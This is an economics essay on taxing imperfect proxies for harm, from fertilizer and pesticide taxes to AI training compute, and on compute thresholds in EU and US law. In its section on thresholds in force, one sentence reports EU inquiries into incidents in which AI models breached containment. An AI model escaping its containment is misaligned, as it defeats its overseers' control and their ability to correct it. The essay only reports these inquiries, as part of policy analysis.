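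Fuel-economy rules do far worse because they ignore how long cars last. A car that runs for 200,000 miles burns twice as much petrol as an equally efficient one scrapped at 100,000, yet both face the same implicit tax. Jacobsen and colleagues estimated lifetime mileage from the last odometer readings of scrapped cars. They found that fuel-economy ratings explained 29% of the variation in lifetime petrol use for all vehicles together, 18% for cars alone and 12% for light trucks. Across several versions of the calculation, they conclude that the rules recover about a quarter to a third of the gain from a policy that also accounts for longevity. For 1990 models, they estimate that the rules forgo $2.7 billion of a possible gain of about $3.5 billion.

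Counting FLOPs accurately would not make training compute a good proxy for risk if models trained with the same compute differed greatly in what they could do or how many people used them. Similarly, a fuel-economy rating accurately measures a car's fuel use per mile but is a poor proxy for its lifetime emissions, which also depend on how far the car is driven.

The equivalent regression for AI would relate each model's expected harm to its training compute, but no one has observed the expected harms. Experts could estimate them, but random errors in the estimates would make compute look like a worse proxy than it is. If noise accounted for half the variance in the estimates, a measured R² of 0.3 would correspond to a true R² of 0.6. The fitted line also has an intercept, which would mean a fixed charge (or rebate) per model on top of the rate per FLOP. A plain compute tax has no such charge,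 so it could do worse than the R² implies.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula 1/(1 + CV²) understates the share of the ideal gain that the proxy captures when the ideal tax would eliminate the worst uses. If each of the three uses starts at 5 units instead of 20, a $9 tax ends the most harmful use after a cut of 5 units, and the gain from that use is $32.50 instead of $40.50. The $4 tax still produces a total gain of $24, which is now 69 percent of the ideal. This matters a great deal for long-tailed harms, because the formula keeps adding gains from cuts in the worst uses even after those uses have fallen to zero. The 0.5 percent in the table above therefore suggests that the proxy performs very poorly, but it should not be read as a forecast.

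Unequal responses to the tax can raise or lower the share of the ideal gain it captures. If the $9 use responds twice as strongly as the other two, Diamond's best rate rises to $5.25 and captures 66 percent of the ideal gain. If it responds only a quarter as strongly, the best rate is $2.33 and captures 49 percent. Charging the plain average of $4 in this second case would capture only 24 percent.

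An input tax works much less well as a proxy when users can reduce harm cheaply. In the original example, with 20 units of each use, suppose a $10 filter cuts the harm from the worst use from $9 to $2 per unit. Under a tax on the harm itself, these users buy the filter and keep using 18 units. Harm from this use falls from $180 to $36, and after subtracting $10 for the filter and $2 for the units given up, the gain is $132. The ideal total gain is now $134.50. Under the input tax, nobody buys the filter and the total gain is still $24, or 18 percent of the ideal. A compute tax would fall short in the same way if something made AI models much safer at low cost without changing their training compute.

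Harm per unit may not be constant either. Once a model with some dangerous ability is freely available, a second model with the same ability probably adds less risk than the first did, so the right tax on each would depend on what other developers had already released.

People can also switch between products. Jacobsen and colleagues show that R² understates the share of the ideal gain that a tax recovers when products with similar tax errors are close substitutes, and overstates it when products with similar values of the taxed quantity are close substitutes. For 1990 cars, making such pairs closer substitutes moved the true share from 0.24 to 0.27 in the first case and to 0.19 in the second. A separate problem arises when people switch to something the tax doesn't cover. Tarduno, in *For Whom the Bridge Tolls*, estimated the best uniform charges for proposed congestion zones in three American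 cities, where drivers can avoid the charge by travelling at another time or by another route. Those diversions made the best charge lower than the harm a trip does, and the best peak-hour charges recovered only 30 to 40 percent of the ideal gain.

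## Fertilizer taxes and nitrogen runoff

Farm pollution is a harder test for an input tax than carbon is. Nitrogen fertilizer raises crop yields, but some of the nitrogen escapes into water and air, and the price of fertilizer doesn't include the cost of the resulting damage. Suppliers know how many kilograms they sell, but farms have no meters for the nitrogen they lose. Finland began taxing fertilizer in 1976, Sweden and Austria followed in the 1980s, and economists have simulated many other versions of the tax.

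### Why nobody meters a field

An inspector can meter a factory's waste water where it leaves through a pipe, but nitrogen seeps down through the soil under the whole field, runs off its edges in the rain and soon mixes with nitrogen from the neighbours. Goetz, Schmid and Lehmann (2006) stress in *Determining the economic gains from regulation at the extensive and intensive margins* that soil also stores nitrogen from one year to the next. The nitrate (a form of nitrogen that dissolves in water) that reaches a well this spring may therefore come from fertilizer that an earlier crop did not take up. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service concluded in *Economics of Water Quality Protection* (1999) that nobody could monitor runoff at a reasonable cost with the technology of the time.

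A government could instead measure the pollution in a river and charge every farm upstream. Florida came close to this in 1994, when it began charging $24.89 a year for each acre of cropland in the Everglades Agricultural Area. The charge was to rise in steps to as much as $35 by 2006 unless phosphorus, another nutrient in fertilizer, fell by 25 percent across the basin. This gave farmers a reason to put pressure on careless neighbours, which worked because there were few enough farmers. On a river with thousands of farms, one farmer's effort would barely change the bill, and a wet year could cancel out the efforts of every farmer.

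### From a kilogram of fertilizer to a dollar of damage

The share of nitrogen a field loses depends on the soil, because water drains faster through sand than clay. It also depends on timing, since heavy rain just after a farmer spreads fertilizer washes away nitrogen the crop hasn't taken up. Losses rise steeply once a farmer applies more than the plants can use, so the last kilogram on an over-fertilized field does more harm than the first.

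The damage depends on where the nitrogen goes. Some becomes nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, and some becomes ammonia, which forms fine particles that people breathe in. Nitrate may contaminate a drinking-water well or flow down a river and feed algae at the coast. When nitrate travels a long way, microbes convert part of it back into harmless nitrogen gas, so the damage also depends on the distance to vulnerable water.

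In *The social costs of nitrogen*, Keeler, Gourevitch and colleagues (2016) estimated the costs of nitrogen pollution from fertilizer for every county in Minnesota. They first estimated how much of each county's fertilizer nitrogen escapes in each form, assuming for instance that 8 percent becomes ammonia. They then used an air-pollution model to estimate who would breathe the airborne nitrogen, and records from 76,589 wells to predict where nitrate would reach drinking water. Finally, they priced the harm using the value Americans place on a lower risk of death and the cost of cleaning or replacing contaminated water.

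The cost per kilogram of nitrogen ranged from less than $0.001 to more than $10. Ammonia did the most damage around Minneapolis and St Paul, where most Minnesotans live. Nitrate did the most damage in the south-east and centre of the state, where the groundwater has little natural protection.

That range, a factor of more than 10,000, exaggerates the spread in total damage because it covers different forms of nitrogen as well as different places. Nitrous oxide does the same damage wherever it escapes. Keeler and colleagues assumed that about 1 percent of the nitrogen becomes nitrous oxide, at $15.01 per kilogram of the gas, which adds at least 15 cents of damage to every kilogram of fertilizer. With that minimum, total damage per kilogram probably differs between the most and least harmful counties by a factor of tens, not thousands. The true spread could be wider, since county averages hide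 differences between farms, and Keeler and colleagues left out damage to coastal waters because nobody had a good estimate of its cost.

### Lettuce in the Salinas Valley

Even where all the land is alike, fertilizer may be the wrong thing to tax. Larson, Helfand and House, in *Second-Best Tax Policies to Reduce Nonpoint Source Pollution* (1996), studied lettuce in California's Salinas Valley, where nitrate leaches into the groundwater. They ran a computer model of crops and soil 756 times with different combinations of irrigation and fertilizer, and recorded the harvest and the nitrate lost each time. An equation that they fitted to these results accounts for 96 percent of the variation in leaching:

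nitrate leached = −26.06 − 0.152N + 0.158W + 0.000363NW

N is the nitrogen applied, in kilograms per hectare, and W is the irrigation water, in millimetres. A typical grower used 180 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and 750 millimetres of water, which gives about 114 kilograms of nitrate per hectare.

Because of the last term, the harm from fertilizer depends on the amount of water used. Another kilogram of nitrogen adds no nitrate at about 420 millimetres of water, 0.12 kilograms at 750 millimetres, and 0.39 kilograms at 1,500 millimetres. At the typical levels, using 1 percent less water reduces leaching by about 1.5 percent, while using 1 percent less nitrogen reduces it by only 0.2 percent.

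Larson and colleagues then calculated the taxes that would cut leaching by 20 percent. The losses in the table are what growers, suppliers and consumers give up, minus the tax revenue, which the public gains. They exclude the benefit of cleaner groundwater, which is the same in all three cases.

| Tax on | Water used (mm) | Nitrogen used (kg/ha) | Loss per hectare | Tax bill per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
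| Water and nitrogen | 661 | 147 | $9.20 | $132 |
| Water only | 659 | 154 | $9.49 | $138 |
| Nitrogen only | 681 | 104 | $25.59 | $79 |

Taxing water alone costs only 3 percent more than the best combination of both taxes, while taxing nitrogen alone costs nearly three times as much. The nitrogen tax has to more than double the price of fertilizer, and growers then use 42 percent less of it. If they kept irrigating with 750 millimetres of water, the equation implies that the drop in fertilizer would reduce leaching by only about 9 of the required 23 kilograms. The rest comes from growers using less water once they use less fertilizer.

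The table relies on one of three equations that Larson and colleagues fitted for the lettuce harvest. Water was the better input to tax under all three, but the size of its advantage varied widely. Under the equation in which growers could substitute little between water and nitrogen, the loss from the nitrogen tax rose to $446 per hectare, compared with $1.61 for the water tax.

Growers might still prefer the nitrogen tax, because it taxes them $59 less per hectare. A legislature that listened mainly to growers could easily choose the worse tax base.

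The simulations probably make the water tax look better than it is, because growers couldn't reduce leaching by changing when they watered and fertilized. Every run used the same schedule of six waterings and three applications of fertilizer. Neither tax rewards better timing, since it doesn't change the total amount of water or fertilizer used.

A tax on one input can increase pollution if farmers replace that input with something that pollutes more. The USDA Economic Research Service warns that a herbicide tax may lead farmers to control weeds by ploughing more, which lets more soil wash into rivers.

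### One rate or many

Larson and colleagues assumed that all fields were alike. An earlier study, *Regulating nonpoint source pollution under heterogeneous conditions* (Helfand and House, 1995), compared lettuce grown on two Salinas soils and found that uniform input taxes might cost little more than an efficient policy that treated the soils differently. But the USDA Economic Research Service cites three other studies that found site-specific taxes could do significantly better because of local geography and the movement of water, although none of them counted the extra cost of administering such taxes.

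These results can be reconciled because two soils under the same crop in the same valley may differ only moderately in the harm per kilogram of fertilizer. Under the general model's formula, 1/(1 + CV²), a uniform tax would achieve 90 percent of the ideal gain if fertilizer did $1 of harm per kilogram on half the land and $2 on the other half. It would achieve only 15 percent if fertilizer did $10 of harm per kilogram on a tenth of the land and 25 cents on the rest. Helfand and House's result therefore supports a uniform tax in places like the two soils they studied, but is weak evidence about a whole state.

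Claassen and Horan (2001), in *Uniform and Non-Uniform Second-Best Input Taxes*, simulated a fertilizer tax in a market where crop prices respond to the tax. The best uniform rate was considerably higher than the best rate for any individual region, rather than between the regional rates as a weighted average would be. A fertilizer tax that reduces the harvest raises crop prices, which changes what other farmers plant and how much they pollute. Landowners' gains also differed more between regions under the uniform tax than under the regional taxes.

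### Charging for the crop as well

Crops differ in how much nitrogen they take up, so the same dose of fertilizer leaches more nitrogen under some crops than under others. Goetz and colleagues modeled a 20-hectare farm near Lake Baldegg in Switzerland, where nitrate has badly contaminated the groundwater. In their model, the farmer chose crops and fertilizer over 30 years, and nitrogen could build up or run down in the soil. A nitrogen tax combined with a land-use tax that varied by crop was about 18 percent more cost-efficient than a nitrogen tax alone.

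The land-use tax makes up the difference between the harm from a hectare and the nitrogen tax that the farmer already pays on it:

land-use tax = harm from the hectare − nitrogen tax already paid

Suppose each kilogram of nitrate does $1 of harm, and a hectare of some crop receives 100 kilograms of nitrogen and leaches 30 kilograms of nitrate. If one more kilogram of nitrogen would add 0.2 kilograms of nitrate, the correct nitrogen tax is 20 cents per kilogram and the farmer pays $20. The leached nitrate does $30 of harm, so the land-use tax should cover the remaining $10. If one more kilogram of nitrogen would instead add 0.5 kilograms of nitrate, the farmer pays $50 in nitrogen tax and should get $20 back, because the total harm is still $30.

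The nitrogen tax alone gives farmers the right incentive for how heavily to fertilize each crop, but it can still push them towards the wrong crops. Similarly, a tax per FLOP could give a developer the right incentive to train a slightly smaller model but still push it towards the wrong kind of model.

### Taxing only the nitrogen left over

Another possible tax base is excess nitrogen, the amount a farmer applies minus the amount that leaves in the harvest. If a farmer applies 180 kilograms per hectare and 100 leave in the harvest, the excess is 80. If better timing raises the harvested amount to 120 with the same dose, the excess falls to 60 and the tax falls by a quarter. A fertilizer tax would stay the same because the farmer still applies 180 kilograms.

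Abrahams and Shortle, in *The Performance of Compliance Measures and Instruments for Nitrate Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2004), compared a tax on fertilizer with a tax on excess nitrogen in a simulation of American corn. They assumed that pollution was proportional to excess nitrogen, and averaged the results over thousands of combinations of assumptions about farmers' responses, runoff and damage. Without farm support, the best tax on excess nitrogen had an expected net benefit of $71.5 million, compared with $52.5 million for the best fertilizer tax.

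With farm support, the ranking reversed, to $470.0 million for the tax on excess nitrogen and $492.2 million for the fertilizer tax. (The abstract states the ranking backwards.) The simulated support resembled American policy before 1996, paying farmers $2.75 for a bushel of corn that sold for $2.28, so they grew too much. A tax on excess nitrogen amounts to a fertilizer tax with a rebate for every bushel harvested, because a larger harvest removes more nitrogen. That rebate encourages production, which is a drawback when farmers already produce too much. Fertilizer use is a worse measure of pollution than excess nitrogen, but taxing it reduced more of the waste that the subsidy had caused.

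The choice between a tax and a limit mattered even more than the choice of base. Without farm support, the best limit on excess nitrogen produced a net benefit of only about $10,000, because the regulator had to set it without knowing how much compliance would cost. A fertilizer tax did far better, even though fertilizer is a worse base than excess nitrogen. This result is relevant to whether compute should be rationed or taxed, but it depends on Abrahams and Shortle's assumptions about costs and damage. They set total damage at 10 percent of the crop's value, near the middle of the range of earlier estimates, 0.27 to 18.24 percent.

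### When precision costs more than it is worth

A tax base that tracks runoff more closely costs more to administer. To tax excess nitrogen, officials need records of every harvest as well as every purchase. To tax estimated runoff, they also need a model of each field and information about how the farmer works it. *Multiple Agents, and Agricultural Nonpoint-Source Water Pollution Control Policies* (Smith and Tomasi, 1999) shows that well-designed taxes on inputs and on estimated runoff are equally efficient in theory if they cost nothing to administer. In practice, administrative costs can determine which tax is more efficient.

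Vatn (1998) argues in *Input versus Emission Taxes* that economists' usual advice to tax emissions neglects how materials flow through the economy. A material may enter through a few companies and escape in many places. Fertilizer comes from a limited number of manufacturers and importers but leaks from millions of fields, so taxing it at the manufacturer or importer is much cheaper than measuring the runoff. The government has to weigh that saving against the loss of precision from taxing fertilizer instead of runoff.

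An emissions tax is better only if:

extra gain from precision > extra cost of measurement

In the earlier example with three uses of an input, the ideal tax gained $43 and the uniform input tax gained $24. It would therefore be worth paying up to $19 more to measure the harm in each use. Above that, the uniform tax would be better.

*Emission versus Input Taxes for Diffuse Nitrate Pollution Control* compares the two taxes for farms in the Kennet catchment in south-east England. It finds that an input tax is more efficient than an emission tax over a range of pollution targets once the costs of running each policy are included.

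Vatn's argument also supports the carbon tax on fuel, where the government saves on measurement and loses almost no precision. A fertilizer tax sacrifices a great deal of precision, so cheap measurement alone isn't enough to show that the tradeoff is worthwhile.

### What happened when governments taxed fertilizer

Real fertilizer taxes have mostly been simple and uniform. *Experiences with Fertilizer Taxes in Europe* (Rougoor, Van Zeijts and colleagues, 2001) reviews the record up to 1995 in Finland, Sweden and Austria, where the taxes ranged from 10 to 72 percent of the price of fertilizer. It reports price elasticities between −0.1 and −0.5, so a 1 percent increase in price reduced use by 0.1 to 0.5 percent. If those elasticities hold for larger changes, a 10 percent tax would reduce use by 1 to 5 percent, and a 72 percent tax by 5 to 24 percent.

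Austria doesn't fit this arithmetic. Fertilizer use there fell by 15 percent, although the industry at first absorbed the tax rather than passing it on to farmers. Even at the highest elasticity, a fall of that size would require a price increase of about 38 percent. Rougoor and colleagues suggest that growing environmental awareness also played a part. The tax may have contributed by drawing attention to the problem, and a 2025 review of green charges by the Nordic Council of Ministers also raises the possibility of such signalling effects. The whole 15 percent shouldn't be credited to the tax, since farmers might have cut back anyway.

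The effect on pollution is even less certain. Rougoor and colleagues conclude that lower fertilizer use in the three countries "probably" reduced the nitrogen reaching the environment. Lankoski and Ollikainen note in the magazine Choices that the governments had taxed fertilizer largely to raise revenue. Wisconsin and Iowa also taxed it, mainly to pay for pollution programmes. Such taxes raise more money when farmers cut their purchases only slightly. Austria and Finland ended their taxes around the time they joined the European Union in 1995, and Sweden abolished its tax at the end of 2009.

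Denmark tried and failed to introduce a tax on chemical fertilizer, according to Daugbjerg (1998). The Netherlands charged for surplus manure, and in 1998 it introduced a more ambitious system called MINAS. Farmers recorded the nitrogen and phosphate that entered the farm in feed and fertilizer, subtracted what left in milk, meat, crops and manure, and paid a charge if the surplus exceeded an allowance. A dairy farm could therefore reduce its bill by wasting less feed, which would not have been possible under a fertilizer tax.

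The Netherlands ended MINAS because it conflicted with European law, which required limits on how much manure and fertilizer farmers applied to their land. MINAS instead charged farmers for the nutrients they lost. The European Court of Justice ruled against the Netherlands in 2003, and the government replaced MINAS with application limits in 2006. The case shows that a tax can fail because existing law regulates a different quantity, but it isn't evidence that a nutrient surplus is a bad tax base.

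### Denmark's second attempt at a pesticide tax

From 1996, Denmark taxed pesticides at a percentage of their price. Price is a poor proxy for harm, because a cheap old insecticide may be more poisonous than an expensive new one. In 2013 Denmark switched to a tax based on estimated harm. Each product now receives a load score for its danger to human health, its toxicity to wildlife, and its behavior in the environment, such as whether it persists in soil or seeps into groundwater. The initial rate was 107 kroner per load point, plus 50 kroner per kilogram of active ingredient.

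Suppose two insecticides cost 400 kroner for the same area, but one has a load of 0.2 points and the other a load of 2. Under the old tax, the charge was the same for both. Under the new one, the load charge is about 21 kroner for the first and 214 for the second, so a farmer can pay less tax by switching products without spraying less. The officials who set the scores still have to decide how to weigh a risk to bees against a risk to drinking water, and setting risk weights for AI models would require similar judgements.

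Danish farmers stocked up on pesticides before the new tax rates took effect, so the fall in sales afterwards overstated the fall in use. The Nordic Council of Ministers finds a significant gap in the scientific evaluation of green charges generally, partly because governments are reluctant to introduce them in stages that would leave a control group. A government would have the same difficulty learning whether a compute tax reduced risk, and announcing the tax well in advance could set off a rush to train models before it began.

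### Finding the right input

Larson and colleagues derived a rule for choosing which input to tax, and it isn't specific to farming:

loss from the next small cut = tax revenue × percentage cut in pollution / responsiveness

Responsiveness is the percentage by which pollution falls when use of the taxed input falls by 1 percent, including the effect of any changes producers make to their other inputs in response. The best input to tax is the one whose tax causes the smallest loss for a given cut in pollution. In the Salinas Valley that input was water rather than nitrogen, even though the pollutant was nitrate.

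Training compute is the obvious input to tax in AI, as fertilizer was in farming. The number of people using an AI model, or the amount of biological data in its training, might track some risks more closely, though either could be harder to measure. Larson and colleagues could determine which input to tax for lettuce because they had a tested model of how nitrate leaches. No comparable model connects FLOP, or any other input, to the harm an AI system does. As with fertilizer, a single tax rate would be least efficient where that harm varied widely.

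## Training compute as a trigger for rules and as a base for a tax

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which AI models need closer attention, although nobody has a tested model linking FLOP to harm. They set a threshold and impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed it. A threshold can work with a much rougher proxy than a tax can, so these laws don't show that compute tracks risk well enough to tax.

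### From arithmetic to danger in three links

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in detail that compute tracks risk. They reason that more training compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting data), lower loss brings more capability, and more capability brings more risk.

The evidence is best for the link between compute and loss. Researchers have trained series of ever larger models and found that loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law. A simple version is:

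loss = floor + k / C^b

C is training compute, the floor is the error that no amount of training removes, and k and b are constants fitted to the results. If b were 0.15, ten times as much compute would remove about 29 percent of the error above the floor, and another tenfold increase would remove 29 percent of what remained above it. A scaling law holds for a given model design and training method, and it describes pre-training, the large initial run, rather than the adjustments that follow.

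The link from loss to capability is looser. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and that some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Improvements after pre-training can also add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, lists large models that much smaller ones outperform. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The gap in compute is narrower than the gap in size, because Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute.

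Newer models weaken the link further. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem before answering and does better with more time. A few months later the company released o3-mini, a smaller model that matched o1 in mathematics and coding. But Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, points out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. These observations are compatible because a 5- to 20-fold gain from better methods can put a model ahead of one trained with five times as much compute, but not ahead of one trained with a thousand times as much.

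The link from capability to risk is the least certain. A more capable model can help with more dangerous projects, and more people are likely to rely on it. But the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society copes with accidents. Greater capability may also reduce some risks, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler say there are no data to show whether greater capability raises or lowers the risk from such failures overall.

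They conclude that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk." The proxy can be crude even if each of the three links between compute and risk is fairly strong. If each link has a correlation of 0.8 and the errors in the links are unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, and compute explains only 26 percent of the variation in risk.

### Why regulators count FLOP anyway

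The alternatives to compute are hard to use. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare limits based on compute, capability and estimated risk. Estimated risk would be ideal in theory, but they consider the estimates highly unreliable. Capability is a better proxy than compute, but testers cannot measure it until a model exists.

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, because it has to book the chips in advance. A regulator can therefore ask for stronger security before there are any parameters to steal. The calculation takes little work, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that compute is detectable, that suppliers can withhold it, and that the supply chain for chips is concentrated.

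Compute also singles out rich developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP, so a high threshold spares universities and most start-ups. Developers also can't easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a less capable model.

### Thresholds in force

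Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities," and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its training data and number of users. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission must make its case first, but other evidence can decide the outcome.

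A lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or images or video from text, while calling compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities." The guidelines exempt a model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it can only transcribe speech, but still cover an unusually versatile model below the threshold.

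The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment, so its questions concern model behaviour rather than training compute.

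The 10^25 figure appears unchanged as of early December 2026. Experts and EU governments have urged an update, but as of April the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The National Law Review reports that every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a model, but the heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators replaced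 that power with an annual report recommending changes, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. MultiState (2025) described the bill as similar to California's law while it awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

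### Sorting models and pricing FLOP

A threshold only has to classify most models correctly. If a harmless model falls above it, the developer carries out an unnecessary review, and if a dangerous model falls below it, a necessary review doesn't happen, which could be very harmful. But either error affects only the misclassified model, and a regulator with powers like the Commission's can correct it.

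A corrective tax has to equal the harm done by one more FLOP. If the rate is wrong, it distorts the price of every FLOP taxed.

Suppose developers train three models with 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the largest is always the most harmful. The table shows three invented ways expected harm might grow with compute. The last column gives the harm added per 10^24 FLOP between the second model and the third, which is the right average tax over that range.

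| Growth of harm | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Right tax per 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount for each tenfold increase | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million | $11,000 |
| In proportion to compute | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 million |
| With the square of compute | $1 million | $100 million | $10 billion | $110 million |

A threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP identifies the most harmful model in every row. A government could therefore use this threshold successfully for years without learning which row matches reality, even though the right tax differs by a factor of about 10,000 between the top and bottom rows.

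A threshold can also work when harm varies widely among the models above it. Imagine ten models of equal compute above the threshold, nine of which do $1 million of expected harm each and one $91 million. Everything below the threshold is harmless. Ten reviews are enough to find the dangerous model. A uniform tax would be set at the average harm, $10 million per model, and the formula 1/(1 + CV²) gives it only 12 percent of the ideal gain if all ten developers respond equally to the price. (The true share would be higher if the ideal tax stopped the dangerous model altogether.)

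A tax also needs a more exact count than a threshold does. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, but say the exact method isn't critical because the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a threshold, since a run of 10^26 FLOP is far above 10^25 by any method. But at the illustrative rate of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, the developer would owe $100 million for that run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite estimates that training after the initial run takes 10 to 20 percent of the total, so leaving it out would save the developer $10 million to $20 million. They also ask whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data or to redo work after a run fails. The answers would change developers' tax bills, but would affect whether a model crosses a threshold only if it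 was already close.

A tax per FLOP is better than a threshold in one respect, because it creates no sudden jump in cost for developers to avoid. Under the EU rules, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a reason to stop just below the threshold. Most of the practical merits of compute also apply to a tax, including that it can be calculated early and verified by outsiders. These merits make the tax easier to collect, but they don't help a government find the right rate.

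Koessler and colleagues accept compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need further scrutiny and perhaps some precautions. They would then rely mainly on capability tests to decide which safety measures to require. Their doubts about risk estimates also apply to setting the rate of a corrective tax. If a model raises the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, the expected harm is $10 million. An increase of 0.1 points would make it $100 million, and few experts would claim to be able to tell the two increases apart.

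Heim and Koessler would attach cheaper and less final requirements to cruder proxies. By that standard, compute suits a duty to notify or evaluate much better than a tax, because a tax is a direct cost that a developer would not get back if its model later passed a safety test, unless the law provided for a refund. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* makes nearly the same distinction, calling thresholds fine for getting the largest developers to talk to the government but probably ineffective for any regulation that imposes costs.

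### Doubts about compute even as a filter

Hooker thinks compute thresholds, as governments now use them, will probably fail to reduce risk. No law explains why its threshold is 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will emerge at a given scale. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but these harms already appear in models far below either threshold. Hooker proposes adjusting the threshold automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

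Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold, which is only to identify the few models that might do harm on a very large scale. Other rules, they say, can deal with privacy or discrimination in models of any size. They concede that the right level is very uncertain and that a threshold could catch too many models or too few. Their reply is persuasive where a review follows the threshold, as in the EU, because the review can clear a harmless model. It does not support a tax that has no such review.

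Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. They suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Their case rests partly on models like o1, whose ability depends on how much compute they use to answer a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also warns that a model below a training threshold could become as powerful as those above it by using more compute to answer questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't arise from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or run hundreds of small models together as a system more dangerous than one large model.

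Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their rule. The first is that developers might split their spending among several companies to stay below $1 billion, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are few developers to watch. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would then be insufficient, and say they have no very good answer. California's legislature had the same worry. It wrote in SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53*, that models behind the frontier may also come to pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

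Defenders of compute can point out that Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no property of a model that works better as a trigger. They also expect the most powerful models to pass today's thresholds within a few years, so the bigger problem will be that the thresholds cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a rule combining compute with company spending could be a sensible intermediate step. California's rule is close to that, since it combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $500 million in revenue.

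Research spending has the same weakness as compute as a tax base. A research budget of $1 billion is a good reason to inspect a company, but a tax on that budget could charge as much for a dollar spent making a model safer as for a dollar spent making it more powerful.

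## How much harm per FLOP differs between training runs

A flat tax per FLOP treats two training runs that use equal compute as equally dangerous, just as a carbon tax treats two tonnes of CO2 as equally damaging. One way to test this assumption is to compare the danger of runs that used similar amounts of compute. Nobody can observe a model's expected harm, so the comparison has to rely on what the model can do and who can use it.

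### Small models trained on genomes

Evo 2 is a language model that reads DNA and can write long new sequences of it. It was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of the genetic code, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). The largest version in *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on virus genomes, has 40 billion parameters. Training it took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, by the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Its predecessor, Evo 1, had 6.45 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *NABench* (2025). The same rule gives about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP for that model.

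At the illustrative rate of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, the developers would owe $2.2 million for Evo 2 and about $12,000 for Evo 1. A company that trained a chatbot with 10^26 FLOP would owe $100 million.

A biology model good enough to design useful sequences might also help somebody design a more dangerous virus. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI therefore required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) If the two thresholds marked the same level of danger, average harm per FLOP would be 1,000 times higher for a biology model at its threshold than for a general model at its own. But the lower threshold was a precaution and was not based on measured harm.

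Compute may be a poor guide to harm even among biology models. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, that data quality matters much more to their abilities, and that there is little research on how they scale. The results in *ViroBench* are consistent with this. On short viral gene sequences, the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 scored 27.3 percent for matching the real sequence and a 1-billion-parameter version scored 26.9 percent, while guessing among four letters would score about 25 percent. But a sequence can work without resembling a known gene, so these scores are weak evidence about danger either way.

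### Two models and one filter

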